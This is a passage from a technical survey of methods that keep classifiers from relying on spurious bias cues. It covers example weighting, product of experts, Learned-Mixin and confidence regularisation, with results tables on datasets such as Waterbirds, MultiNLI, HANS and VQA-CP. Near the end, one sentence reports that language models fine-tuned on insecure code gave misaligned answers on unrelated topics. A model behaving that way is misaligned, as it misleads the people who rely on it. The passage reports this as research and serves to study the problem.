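They tested the method on the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used and on CivilComments, a set of online comments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the bias cue is the mention of a demographic group.

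| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, LfF | Worst group, JTT | Average, ordinary | Average, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The scores for ordinary training are higher than those Sagawa and colleagues reported, probably because Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including ordinary training, for worst-group accuracy.

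The error set was much less pure than the idea behind the method suggests. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but that group made up only 19.1% of it. The training data has 56 such images, so 49 of them were in an error set of roughly 257. Many of the others were landbirds on water, which are also conflicting. However, waterbirds on water, which are aligned, were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training data. These aligned images were useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

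In another test, they swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, and accuracy barely changed, at 86%. The benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from how much weight each group gets, and hardly at all from finding instructive images. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, the lowest ratio of the four datasets, and the method also gained least there.

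### Mislabelled examples

A model that relies on colour also makes errors on mislabelled images. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which 50 are conflicting and 10 others have wrong labels. The first model errs on 40 of the conflicting examples and all 10 mislabelled ones, and Just Train Twice includes each of these 50 examples 20 times in the new training set. The new set has 950 + 50 × 20 = 1,950 entries.

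| Kind of example | Number | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 940 | 0 | 94% | 48% |
| Conflicting, correct label | 50 | 40 | 5% | 42% |
| Wrong label | 10 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

The method has raised the weight of the conflicting examples as intended, but it has also raised the weight of the wrong labels tenfold. If a 3 in the usual colour for 3s is mislabelled as a 7, the label contradicts both its colour and its shape. Giving this example 20 times the weight teaches the final model that the shape is a 7.

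The problem gets worse when conflicting examples are rarer. If only 5 examples in the thousand were conflicting and the first model misclassified 4 of them, they would get about 6% of the weight and the wrong labels about 16%. A few wrong labels can therefore outweigh the conflicting examples when those are rare, which is also when weighting is most attractive. Learning from Failure has the same weakness. An image that neither model can classify has W = 0.50 in the table above, but the final model's loss on it is high, so it affects training almost as much as a conflicting image.

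One reply is to remove suspicious examples from the error set before repeating it. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, took the vector x that the first model computes for an example just before its output layer, and measured how far it lies from the average for its labelled class:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the class, so the distance gives less weight to directions in which the class varies a lot. They removed examples in the error set that were too far from μ and applied Just Train Twice to the rest.

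They tested this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Negation words are the bias cue in both. The filter found 1,821 outliers in the MultiNLI error set and 2,077 in the FEVER one.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
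| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

The improvements are small, and the worst group on FEVER did not benefit. Chen and colleagues also checked samples of 100 examples for annotation errors. On FEVER they found 24 among the outliers that the filter removed and 1 among the examples it kept. On MultiNLI they found 10 and 4. The filter removes some mislabeled examples, but most of the examples it removes are labeled correctly. Conflicting examples can also lie far from the average of their class, so a stricter filter could remove examples the method needs.

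A more direct way to look for wrong labels is to measure how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this, but would take an enormous amount of computation. Influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model. If g is now the gradient of the loss on an example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, then leaving the example out raises the loss on it by an amount proportional to gᵀH⁻¹g, its *self-influence*. In a spam classification task, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) used this score to decide which training labels a person should check first. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting from the examples with the highest loss. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence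 functions*, flipped 20% of the labels of one class in MNIST and found nearly 90% of the wrong ones.

Weighting, however, needs to tell wrong labels from conflicting examples, and plain MNIST can't test this because it has no colour cue for a digit to conflict with. A network that relies on colour can fit both kinds only by memorising them, so both should have high self-influence. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) treats dataset bias as a problem of mislabelled examples. The resemblance helps in finding conflicting examples when the labels are clean, but it makes them hard to tell from mislabelled ones when some labels are wrong.

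Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, build new conflicting examples instead of repeating the old ones. They start from mixup, a technique that trains on weighted averages of two images, and choose the pairs so that bias cue and label contradict each other. Their auxiliary model places images with similar bias cues close together. For each image, called the query, the method picks a partner in one of two ways, at random for each batch:

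- The partner has the same label and the least similar bias cue. For a red 3, when most 3s are red, this might be a blue 3.
- The partner has a different label and the most similar bias cue. This might be a red 7.

Since most queries are aligned, the partner is probably conflicting. The new image is λ times the query plus (1 − λ) times the partner, with λ at most 1/2, and it has the partner's label. For example, a red 7 with a faint red 3 over it is labeled 7.

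With 0.5% conflicting examples and clean labels, SelecMix reached 70.47% unbiased accuracy on Coloured MNIST, against 63.86% for Learning from Failure in the same experiments. On the BFFHQ faces, the scores were 71.60% and 65.60%. SelecMix was still more accurate than the methods it was compared with when Hwang and colleagues added wrong labels. They attribute this robustness to mixup itself, which is plausible, since a network sees a wrongly labelled image in a different mixture each time and cannot memorise it so easily. The choice of partners does not explain the robustness, because a red 3 with the wrong label 7 looks like an excellent partner for a correctly labelled red 3, and the method will often select it. Hwang and colleagues also warn that SelecMix can increase reliance on the bias cue if the network does not learn that cue first.

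### When the weights carry no information

Weighting requires a biased model that is more wrong about some examples than others. Clark and colleagues built a case where the biased model's errors hardly vary in this way. They added a token (0, 1 or 2) to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis and used a biased model that saw only the token. In the *Indicator* version, the token matches the label 80% of the time (0 for entailment, for example). In the *Excluder* version, it matches only 3% of the time, so each token nearly rules out one of the three classes but doesn't help distinguish between the other two. At test time, the tokens are random.

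On the Indicator data, weighting raised accuracy from 69.36% to 75.44%. On the Excluder data, it raised accuracy only from 68.06% to 70.36%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gave 77.33% there, and training on random tokens gave 78.94%. The biased model gives the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every Excluder example, so nearly every example gets the same weight.

The table shows how far the rule falls short, assuming that the biased model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data and that the three classes are equally common.

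| Version | Examples that go against the token's usual pattern | Their share of the data | Weight of each | Weight of the rest | Their share of total weight | Share needed to make token and label unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Token does not match the label | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 53% | 67% |
| Excluder | Token matches the label | 3% | 0.97 | 0.515 | 5.5% | 33% |

In the Indicator data the weights remove most of the correlation, and in the Excluder data they leave most of it in place.

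Clark and colleagues conclude that weighting methods need at least a small number of bias-free examples. But 3% of the Excluder examples are exceptions to the bias, and part of the problem is the formula 1 − p. An alternative weight is 1 / p(y | b), where b is the value of the bias cue. Examples with cue b and label y make up a share p(b) · p(y | b) of the data. Multiplying by the weight leaves p(b), which is the same for every label, so the cue no longer predicts the label. On the Excluder data, this would give the exceptions about 16 times the weight of the other examples, where 1 − p gives them less than twice the weight. Clark and colleagues did not test this rule, and it has drawbacks. A third of the total weight would rest on 3% of the examples, including any that are mislabeled, and a biased model that gave an exception a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.03 would multiply that example's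 weight by ten.

A recent method comes close to this formula. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) weights each sentence pair by

1 / (confidence^λ + ε)

where the confidence is that of a hypothesis-only model, λ sets how strongly it counts and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight finite. Despite its name, the method multiplies no predictions together. It adds almost nothing to the cost, with about three hours on one graphics card for the full dataset both with and without the weights. But the confidence in the formula depends on the input and not on the label. If it means the highest probability the model gives to any class, a pair on which the hypothesis-only model is confidently wrong gets as little weight as one on which it is confidently right, and such pairs are the most useful conflicting examples.

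No weighting formula helps if there are no conflicting examples. The biased model is then right about everything, so all the weights are equally small, and multiplying every loss by the same number changes only the size of the training steps. The error set in Just Train Twice would be empty, or would contain only mislabeled images and images that are hard for some other reason. Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes conflicting examples exist.

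A few conflicting examples may not be enough either, because once a network has memorised them, their loss is close to zero and even a very large weight has little effect. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that weighting examples works only when combined with something that limits memorisation, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights.

### The difference from boosting and focal loss

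Giving more weight to mistakes is an old idea in machine learning. Boosting trains a series of models, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines all their predictions by voting, since the earlier models are weak but useful. The methods above use only the final model, because the first model relies on the wrong cue and including its vote would bring that cue back into the predictions.

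Focal loss uses only the model being trained. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ is often 2. Examples with low p therefore get more weight, whatever makes them hard. Suppose the final model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 on an aligned image with an unusually messy digit. Focal loss with γ = 2 gives the image a weight of 0.49, but Learning from Failure gives it less than 0.01 if the biased model's probability for the correct label is 0.99. For a conflicting image that the final model has already learned, with a probability of 0.90, the weight is 0.01 under focal loss and 0.97 in Learning from Failure.

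Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the separate model matters. They compared Just Train Twice with CVaR DRO, which, like focal loss, concentrates on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. On the Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% with CVaR DRO and 86.7% with Just Train Twice. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples CVaR DRO selected at different points in training, compared with 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice. Recomputing the error set every ten passes from the final model's mistakes also lowered accuracy, to 77.1%.

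### Other recent variants

Newer work has extended weighting to data with more complicated labels. *EMO-Debias* (2025) applies it to gender bias in recognising emotions from speech, where one recording can express several emotions. An example can then be partly aligned, since the biased model may be right about one emotion and wrong about another. The method computes the losses for each emotion and adds up the results, so that the final model's training gives more weight to the emotions to which the biased model assigns low confidence. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same idea to the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. It reweights pairs of answers and then trains again.

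Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, go further and discard most of the data. They argue that common measures of a training example's difficulty mostly reflect the bias cue, so an example can look easy because its background is typical even if the object in it is hard to recognise. They score the difficulty of the bias cue and the intended cue separately, in two stages, and select informative examples both with and without the misleading correlation. In their experiments, ordinary training on this selection, which can be as small as 10% of the original data, did better than the leading debiasing methods they compared it with. If that result holds on other datasets, choosing the right examples once and training on them equally may provide much of the benefit of weighting.

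## Combining the two models' predictions during training

Weighting changes how much each example counts. Combining the two models' predictions makes the final model supply only what the biased model lacks. The simplest version is the *product of experts*. If p holds the final model's class probabilities and b the biased model's, the combined prediction is

c = softmax(log p + log b), or c_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j for class k.

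Clark and colleagues freeze the biased model and train the final model to minimize the cross-entropy of c. At test time they use p alone.

### What the final model learns from each example

Let z_k be the final model's logit for class k, so that p_k is proportional to exp(z_k), and let y be the correct class. The loss on the combined prediction is

L = −log c_y = −z_y − log b_y + log Σ_j b_j exp(z_j).

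Differentiating with respect to z_k gives

dL/dz_k = c_k − 1 for the correct class, and c_k for every other class.

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with the combined probability in place of the final model's own.

Suppose there are three classes and the biased model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. An untrained final model gives each class 1/3, so the combined prediction equals the biased model's prediction, b. The gradient on the correct class's logit then has size 0.10 if class 1 is correct and 0.95 if class 2 is correct, whereas ordinary training would give 0.67 in both cases. The table adds two situations from later in training and compares the product with the rule that weights each example by 1 − b_y.

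| Final model's probabilities | Correct class | Ordinary training | Weighting by 1 − b_y | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 (biased model right) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 (biased model wrong) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2 (biased model wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1 (biased model right) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

In the third row, the final model classifies a bias-conflicting example correctly with 90% confidence, but the gradient is still large because the final model has to outweigh the biased one. The gradient would fall to 0.10 only at about 99% confidence. In the last row, the final model is confidently wrong about a bias-aligned example. Weighting leaves almost no gradient from this error, while the product still corrects it.

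The product can also change the direction of an update, which a weight cannot. In the Excluder test, where a token nearly rules out one class, the biased model's probabilities are about 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 for classes 1, 2 and 3. Suppose class 2 is correct and the final model is untrained. Weighting pushes the logits of classes 1 and 3 down equally, so the final model still learns that the token rules out class 1. With the product, the gradient is 0.03 for class 1 and 0.485 for class 3, so nearly all of the downward push goes to class 3. This probably explains why the product did so much better than weighting on that test.

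### Why multiply the probabilities

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a short derivation. Split the input x into the bias features x_b, such as the number of shared words, and a part x_r that holds all the other information. Writing P for true probabilities, they reason as follows:

1. P(y | x) = P(y | x_b, x_r), because the two parts together contain the whole input.
2. This is proportional to P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y, x_r), by Bayes' rule.
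3. If x_b and x_r are independent given the label, this equals P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y).
4. By Bayes' rule again, this is proportional to P(y | x_r) · P(y | x_b) / P(y).

The biased model estimates P(y | x_b). If training fits the product of the two models' predictions to P(y | x), the final model learns P(y | x_r), the prediction one would make without the bias features. For example, suppose two classes are equally common, word overlap favours entailment by 9 to 1, and the rest of the sentence pair favours non-entailment by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 3 for entailment, so an accurate model of the training data would choose entailment, but the final model alone should choose non-entailment.

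The combined prediction leaves out the division by P(y), the frequency of each class. In MultiNLI this makes no difference because the classes are equally common. In question answering over a passage, the biased model cannot easily learn how common each class is. In visual question answering, the aim is to remove the influence of common answers anyway.

Step 3 is the hardest to satisfy. It holds by construction in Biased MNIST, because the colour of a 3 depends only on its being a 3, not on how someone drew it. It may not hold for text. For example, if hurried annotators wrote contradictions that were both shorter and more likely to contain "not", the presence of "not" would still give information about the rest of the hypothesis even when the label was known.

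The final model also receives the whole input, including x_b, so its architecture does not restrict it to x_r. It serves as a model of x_r only to the extent that the biased model's probabilities are accurate and the independence assumption holds.

### When the final model cancels the biased one

To see what happens without independence, Clark and colleagues built a third synthetic version of MultiNLI, called *Dependent*. In 80% of the training examples, the hypothesis starts with a token that matches the label with 90% probability and ends with a "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the last is "1". The biased model sees only the first token, so unlike the final model, it cannot tell when that token is useless.

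When the last token was "1", the final model gave the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%. Since the first token is random in these cases, the average should be about 33%. During training, the final model had learned to subtract the biased model's expected contribution where the biased model would be wrong. The biased model isn't used at test time, so this subtraction left the final model biased in the opposite direction.

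A calculation shows how strong this effect could be if the sentences themselves contained no evidence. Averaged over the training data, the first token indicates the correct class in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 / 3, or 79%, of cases, and a biased model that matches this gives the other two classes 10.7% each. When the first token is random, the final model would have to disfavour the indicated class, giving it only 6%, to bring the combined prediction back to one third for each class. When the token is informative, the final model would have to favour that class, giving it 55%, to bring the combined prediction for it up to 90%.

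The accuracies are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy on tests where the tokens are random and on tests where they follow the training pattern. A model that did not use the tokens would be equally accurate on both.

| Training | Random tokens | Tokens as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.23% | 87.90% |
| Product of experts | 71.85% | 84.98% |
| Learned-Mixin | 75.75% | 77.70% |
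| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 75.79% | 76.65% |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.86% | 78.86% |

### Letting the model decide when to trust the bias

*Learned-Mixin*, the method in the third row, adjusts the biased model's influence for each example:

c = softmax(log p + α(x) · log b)

Here α(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)), where h is the final model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned with the rest of the final model. The formula keeps α above zero, so training cannot reverse the biased model's predictions. The method is an ordinary product of experts when α = 1, and the biased model's influence disappears as α approaches 0.

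On the Dependent data, α was close to 0 for one setting of the last token and averaged 1.91 for the other, so the method gave the biased model almost no weight where it was useless. The average probability of the class indicated by a random token was then 34.5%, close to the correct value of one third.

This flexibility also allows training to set α to zero everywhere and let the final model learn the bias cue itself. The loss on the training data would be just as low. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on several tasks, and added the penalty

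R = w_H · H(softmax(α(x) · log b))

where w_H is the strength of the penalty and H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the entropy is 1.10 at α = 0, 0.39 at α = 1 and 0.04 at α = 2. The penalty therefore rewards a larger α and keeps the biased model in the combination.

The penalty needs a suitable strength, which was chosen by accuracy on the test set because none of the datasets had development data with a similar shift. Results with the penalty are therefore optimistic for anyone who cannot see the test data in advance. The chosen strengths ranged from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on adversarial question answering.

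### Visual question answering

If most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, a model can answer a question about a banana's colour without using the picture. VQA-CP v2, the visual question answering test on which weighting made little difference, penalises such guessing. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data.

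Clark and colleagues used a biased model that sees only which of 65 types a question belongs to. Test accuracy was 39.18% with ordinary training, 39.93% with the product of experts and 48.69% with Learned-Mixin. Adding the entropy penalty to Learned-Mixin raised accuracy to 52.05%, but the gain of over nine points from Learned-Mixin alone does not depend on tuning the penalty. The product of experts probably helped so little because question types differ greatly in how reliable their common answers are. Learned-Mixin's α tended to be higher where those answers were more reliable, and its rank correlation with the biased model's expected accuracy was 0.77. For example, α was 0.87 for a white door and 0.11 for a purple tennis court, where the usual answer "white" is wrong.

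*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) adds a branch that takes only the question as input and outputs a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. The method multiplies the final model's raw scores by the mask before computing the loss. The product of experts multiplies probabilities instead, but the effect on training is similar. In the paper's example, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.80 to 0.94, which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the mask favours the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The method trains the branch together with the final model and removes it afterwards.

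RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. The gain is uneven, though.

| Answer type | Ordinary training | RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42.85% | 68.65% |
| Number | 12.81% | 20.28% |
| Other | 43.20% | 43.18% |

If the method had made the final model use images better in general, accuracy should also have risen on "other" questions, which ask about things such as colours and objects. On a yes-or-no question, a model that avoids the usual training answer has only one alternative, which is more often right because the answers shift between training and test. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding common training answers rather than better use of the image.

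Researchers still use VQA-CP, and *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) lists RUBi and Learned-Mixin among the many methods tested on it. The best scores are now well above those of 2019. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% with LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, for a method that trains on a teacher model's probabilities. This improvement comes partly from the stronger network, so it is weak evidence of which training objective is better.

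### The same objective as residual fitting

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, derived the product of experts differently. Their method, DRiFt, treats the biased model's logits as an initial prediction and trains the final model to correct it. It adds the two models' logits and computes the loss on the sum. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and renormalising, so DRiFt's objective is identical to that of the product of experts.

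Their analysis splits the loss, leaving out a constant, into two terms:

L = −log p_y + log Σ_k p_k b_k

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is larger when the two models put their probability on the same classes. Written this way, the product of experts is a task loss plus a penalty on similarity, like the general formula L(f) + λ · D(f, g) with λ = 1. If the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 1, the gradients of the two terms cancel and the final model learns nothing from the example. If the biased model gives every class the same probability, the second term is constant and the final model trains on cross-entropy alone.

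They compared three biased models: BERT given only the hypothesis, a bag-of-words classifier given both sentences, and a classifier with hand-made features for word overlap and negation. The final model was also BERT. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, on the non-entailment pairs in each of the three parts of HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data.

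| Biased model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5% |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3% |
| Bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1% |
| Hand-made features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7% |

Hand-made features helped most on two of the three parts, as expected, since they measure word overlap. But the largest gain on the first part came from the hypothesis-only model, which cannot detect overlap, so removing the intended cue cannot explain that gain. Random variation between training runs may contribute, since scores on HANS are known to be unstable.

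Training against a bag-of-words model can also discourage the final model from using valid evidence, because words without their order are still informative, though not sufficient for the task. This training lowered the MultiNLI accuracy of Decomposable Attention, an older network that also ignores word order, from 72.2% to 56.3%, because the network could learn little that the bag-of-words model had not already learned. BERT, which could learn more, lost only 2.4 points.

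Discarding every example that the biased model classified correctly worked much worse than the product of experts. When the biased model used hand-made features, BERT trained this way scored 51.7% on MultiNLI. The product of experts keeps those examples and learns from them wherever the biased model is unsure or the final model disagrees.

### Weak learners that need no description of the bias

All these biased models require someone to know where the bias is. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced them with a small general-purpose language model, which they call a *weak learner*. It was the 4-million-parameter version of BERT that Jeon and colleagues later used. They fine-tuned it with ordinary cross-entropy on the same data as the final model, then froze it and trained BERT-base with it in a product of experts.

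To find out what the weak learner had learned, they sorted by hand 1,000 MultiNLI training examples on which it was confidently wrong. It had wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and the hypothesis in these nearly always contained a negation word. It had wrongly predicted entailment in another 51%, and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. The weak learner had thus found, without being told, the two cues that researchers had already identified in this dataset.

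The final model's accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule rose from 26.74% to 56.41%. However, accuracy fell from 98.12% to 81.13% on the pairs that follow the rule, and from 84.52% to 81.35% on ordinary MultiNLI data. To limit these drops, ordinary cross-entropy on the final model's own predictions was added to the training loss, with a weight of 0.3 against 1.0 for the product. This raised MultiNLI accuracy to 83.32%, but reduced accuracy on the contradicting HANS pairs to 41.35%.

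Training can also fail when the weak learner is too strong. With a biased model of 41.4 million parameters, the final model scored 97% on the HANS pairs that contradict the rule, but 3% on those that follow it and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. Testing only on bias-conflicting examples would have missed this failure. A biased model that large had learned much of the task, so the final model could reduce the combined loss mainly by opposing it on the remaining errors.

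Jeon and colleagues' yes-or-no classifiers, which they call *bias experts*, also work in a product of experts. Most of their improvement on HANS came from the lexical-overlap part, where accuracy on non-entailment pairs was 83.7%, against 66.0% with a single weak learner. On the subsequence part it was only 26.4%, against 18.0%. They also tested fact verification on FEVER and FEVER Symmetric, a version in which the answer can't be guessed from the claim's wording. The final model scored 68.1% on FEVER Symmetric, against 63.1% for ordinary training, with no loss on FEVER itself.

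The next table collects the main results on HANS. All the final models are BERT-base, but the rows come from four studies, so small differences mean little. In these studies, models trained the ordinary way scored 84.2% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and 61.1% to 62.4% on HANS. HANS accuracy here is the average over pairs that follow the overlap rule and pairs that contradict it.

| Objective | Biased model | MultiNLI | HANS |
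|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Word-overlap features | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Learned-Mixin | Word-overlap features | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | Word-overlap features | 84.0% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | Weak learner | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| Product plus ordinary loss | Weak learner | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Product plus ordinary loss | Bias experts | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| Confidence regularisation | Word-overlap features | 84.3% | 69.1% |

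### Lower accuracy on ordinary data

Most of these methods lose some in-distribution accuracy. Part of the loss is intended, since the bias cue helps on data like the training set. But the final model also learns little from examples that the biased model can solve. Clark and colleagues note that this effectively shrinks the training set, and that a better method would make the final model solve those examples in a different way from the biased model.

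In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT in a product of experts with a biased model that used word-overlap features. Most of the errors this added on MultiNLI were on examples that the biased model had classified correctly. Combining the two models again at test time restored the lost MultiNLI accuracy, but HANS accuracy returned to its original level.

Their alternative, the last row in the table above, is *confidence regularisation*. It uses the biased model to adjust the labels instead of merging predictions:

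1. Train a *teacher*, a network identical to the final model, in the ordinary way, and record its class probabilities t for every training example.
2. Let β be the biased model's probability for the correct class.
3. Replace the label with the softened target s_k = t_k^(1 − β) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − β).
4. Train the final model to match these targets.

The target is nearly the teacher's own prediction when β is close to 0, and nearly uniform when β is close to 1. For example, if the teacher gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the target is about 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06 when β = 0.05, and about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 when β = 0.9. In the second case, the final model still learns which class is most likely, but not to be confident about it.

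On HANS, confidence regularisation scored 69.1% and the product of experts 69.2%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.6 points over five runs. Of the two, only the product lowered accuracy on the official MultiNLI test, by 1.6 points. Confidence regularisation also had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy on MultiNLI, at 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the product and 9.0 for ordinary training. Training on the teacher's probabilities without the adjustment for bias already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so part of confidence regularisation's improvement does not depend on the biased model.

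The method did not avoid the trade-off in every case. Utama and colleagues trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to recognise duplicates. Word overlap is again the bias cue. They tested on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing.

| Training | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 9.8% |
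| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Neither method got close to solving the task. The biased model was right on almost 80% of the Quora training examples, and it gave the correct class a probability above 0.8 in 53% of all Quora examples, compared with only 12% on MultiNLI. The softened targets are therefore nearly uniform for much of the Quora training set, which leaves the final model with little to learn from.

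Question answering over text shows a similar trade-off. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that closely resembles the question but does not answer it. Clark and colleagues used a biased model that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question. Their final model was BiDAF, a network that predates BERT. Sanh and colleagues used their weak learner as the biased model and BERT as the final model. The table gives F1 scores.

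| Final model and objective | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, ordinary training | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| BiDAF, product of experts | 47.17 | 78.63 |
| BiDAF, Learned-Mixin | 42.25 | 80.39 |
| BiDAF, Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 51.84 | 75.94 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 53.98 | 88.68 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.92 | 83.11 |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 56.80 | 86.49 |

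Without the penalty, Learned-Mixin brought no improvement here, because α averaged only 0.13 and the biased model had little influence. The penalty raised the average to 5.16, so the largest gain in the table depends entirely on a setting chosen on the test set. The biased model was also built using knowledge of how the distractors were made. It ignored pronouns and numbers, which distractors never share with the question. Without this adjustment, the best score was 48.30. For BERT, adding the ordinary loss helped on both tests. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak learner had learned useful information in this task, which the final model should not avoid altogether.

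### How much of the bias remains

A model can score higher on a challenge set and still use the bias cue. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) measures the remaining bias by comparing accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test with accuracy on a hard subset that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The gap was 7.8 points for BERT with ordinary training, and between 3.0 and 6.6 points for three earlier methods that use a biased model, including the weak learner.

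Their own method removes the hypothesis-only bias by design. It trains a model to generate the premise from the hypothesis and a label, then picks the label that makes the actual premise most likely. It treats all labels as equally probable beforehand, so the hypothesis alone cannot favour any of them. Using BART, a pretrained text generator, they got 64.2% on the ordinary test and 64.1% on the hard one. The near-zero gap suggests that the hard pairs are not inherently much harder, and that the other methods' gaps do reflect remaining bias. But BART with ordinary training got 78.8% on the hard pairs. It still used the bias cue, which misleads on those pairs, yet scored nearly 15 points higher because it had learned the task much better.

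### Larger language and vision-language models

Nearly all of these comparisons use final models with about 110 million parameters or fewer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, which introduced the weighting method from 2026, uses a model with only 14 million. The method reduced agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, and accuracy from 89.30% to 89.10%. The paper's graph of results at different weighting strengths uses simulated data, so it is not evidence for the chosen strength.

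The problem persists in larger models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examines five vision-language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families and concludes that expectations from language can override what the image shows. In both the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, completions tended to be less accurate when the language expectation was stronger. This is an association across 2,839 test items, and the study does not train the models against a biased one.

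The method most similar to those above is in *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which works with multimodal large language models. It compares a model's prediction from the full input with its predictions from the text or the image alone, so the model serves as its own biased model. One version subtracts the misleading contribution only at inference. Another encourages a wrong answer during training when the model sees only the misleading context. According to the paper, this kind of training can itself lead to hallucinations. The paper also adds a component that routes each input to different expert networks.

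Fine-tuning a large language model on a narrow task can also introduce unwanted behaviour elsewhere. One example in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) is models that give misaligned answers on unrelated topics after training on insecure code. The paper's method first runs ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, and identifies the unwanted factor from those weights. It then trains again and removes the part of each update that would increase reliance on that factor. As in the methods above, the first model reveals the bias, but this method uses its weights and never combines its predictions with the final model's. It leaves the pretrained model's existing use of the factor in place, since the factor may also carry real information about the task. In 2019, He and colleagues made the same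 point about words, arguing that the problem is a feature's relation to the label and not the feature itself.

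## Making the final model independent of the biased one

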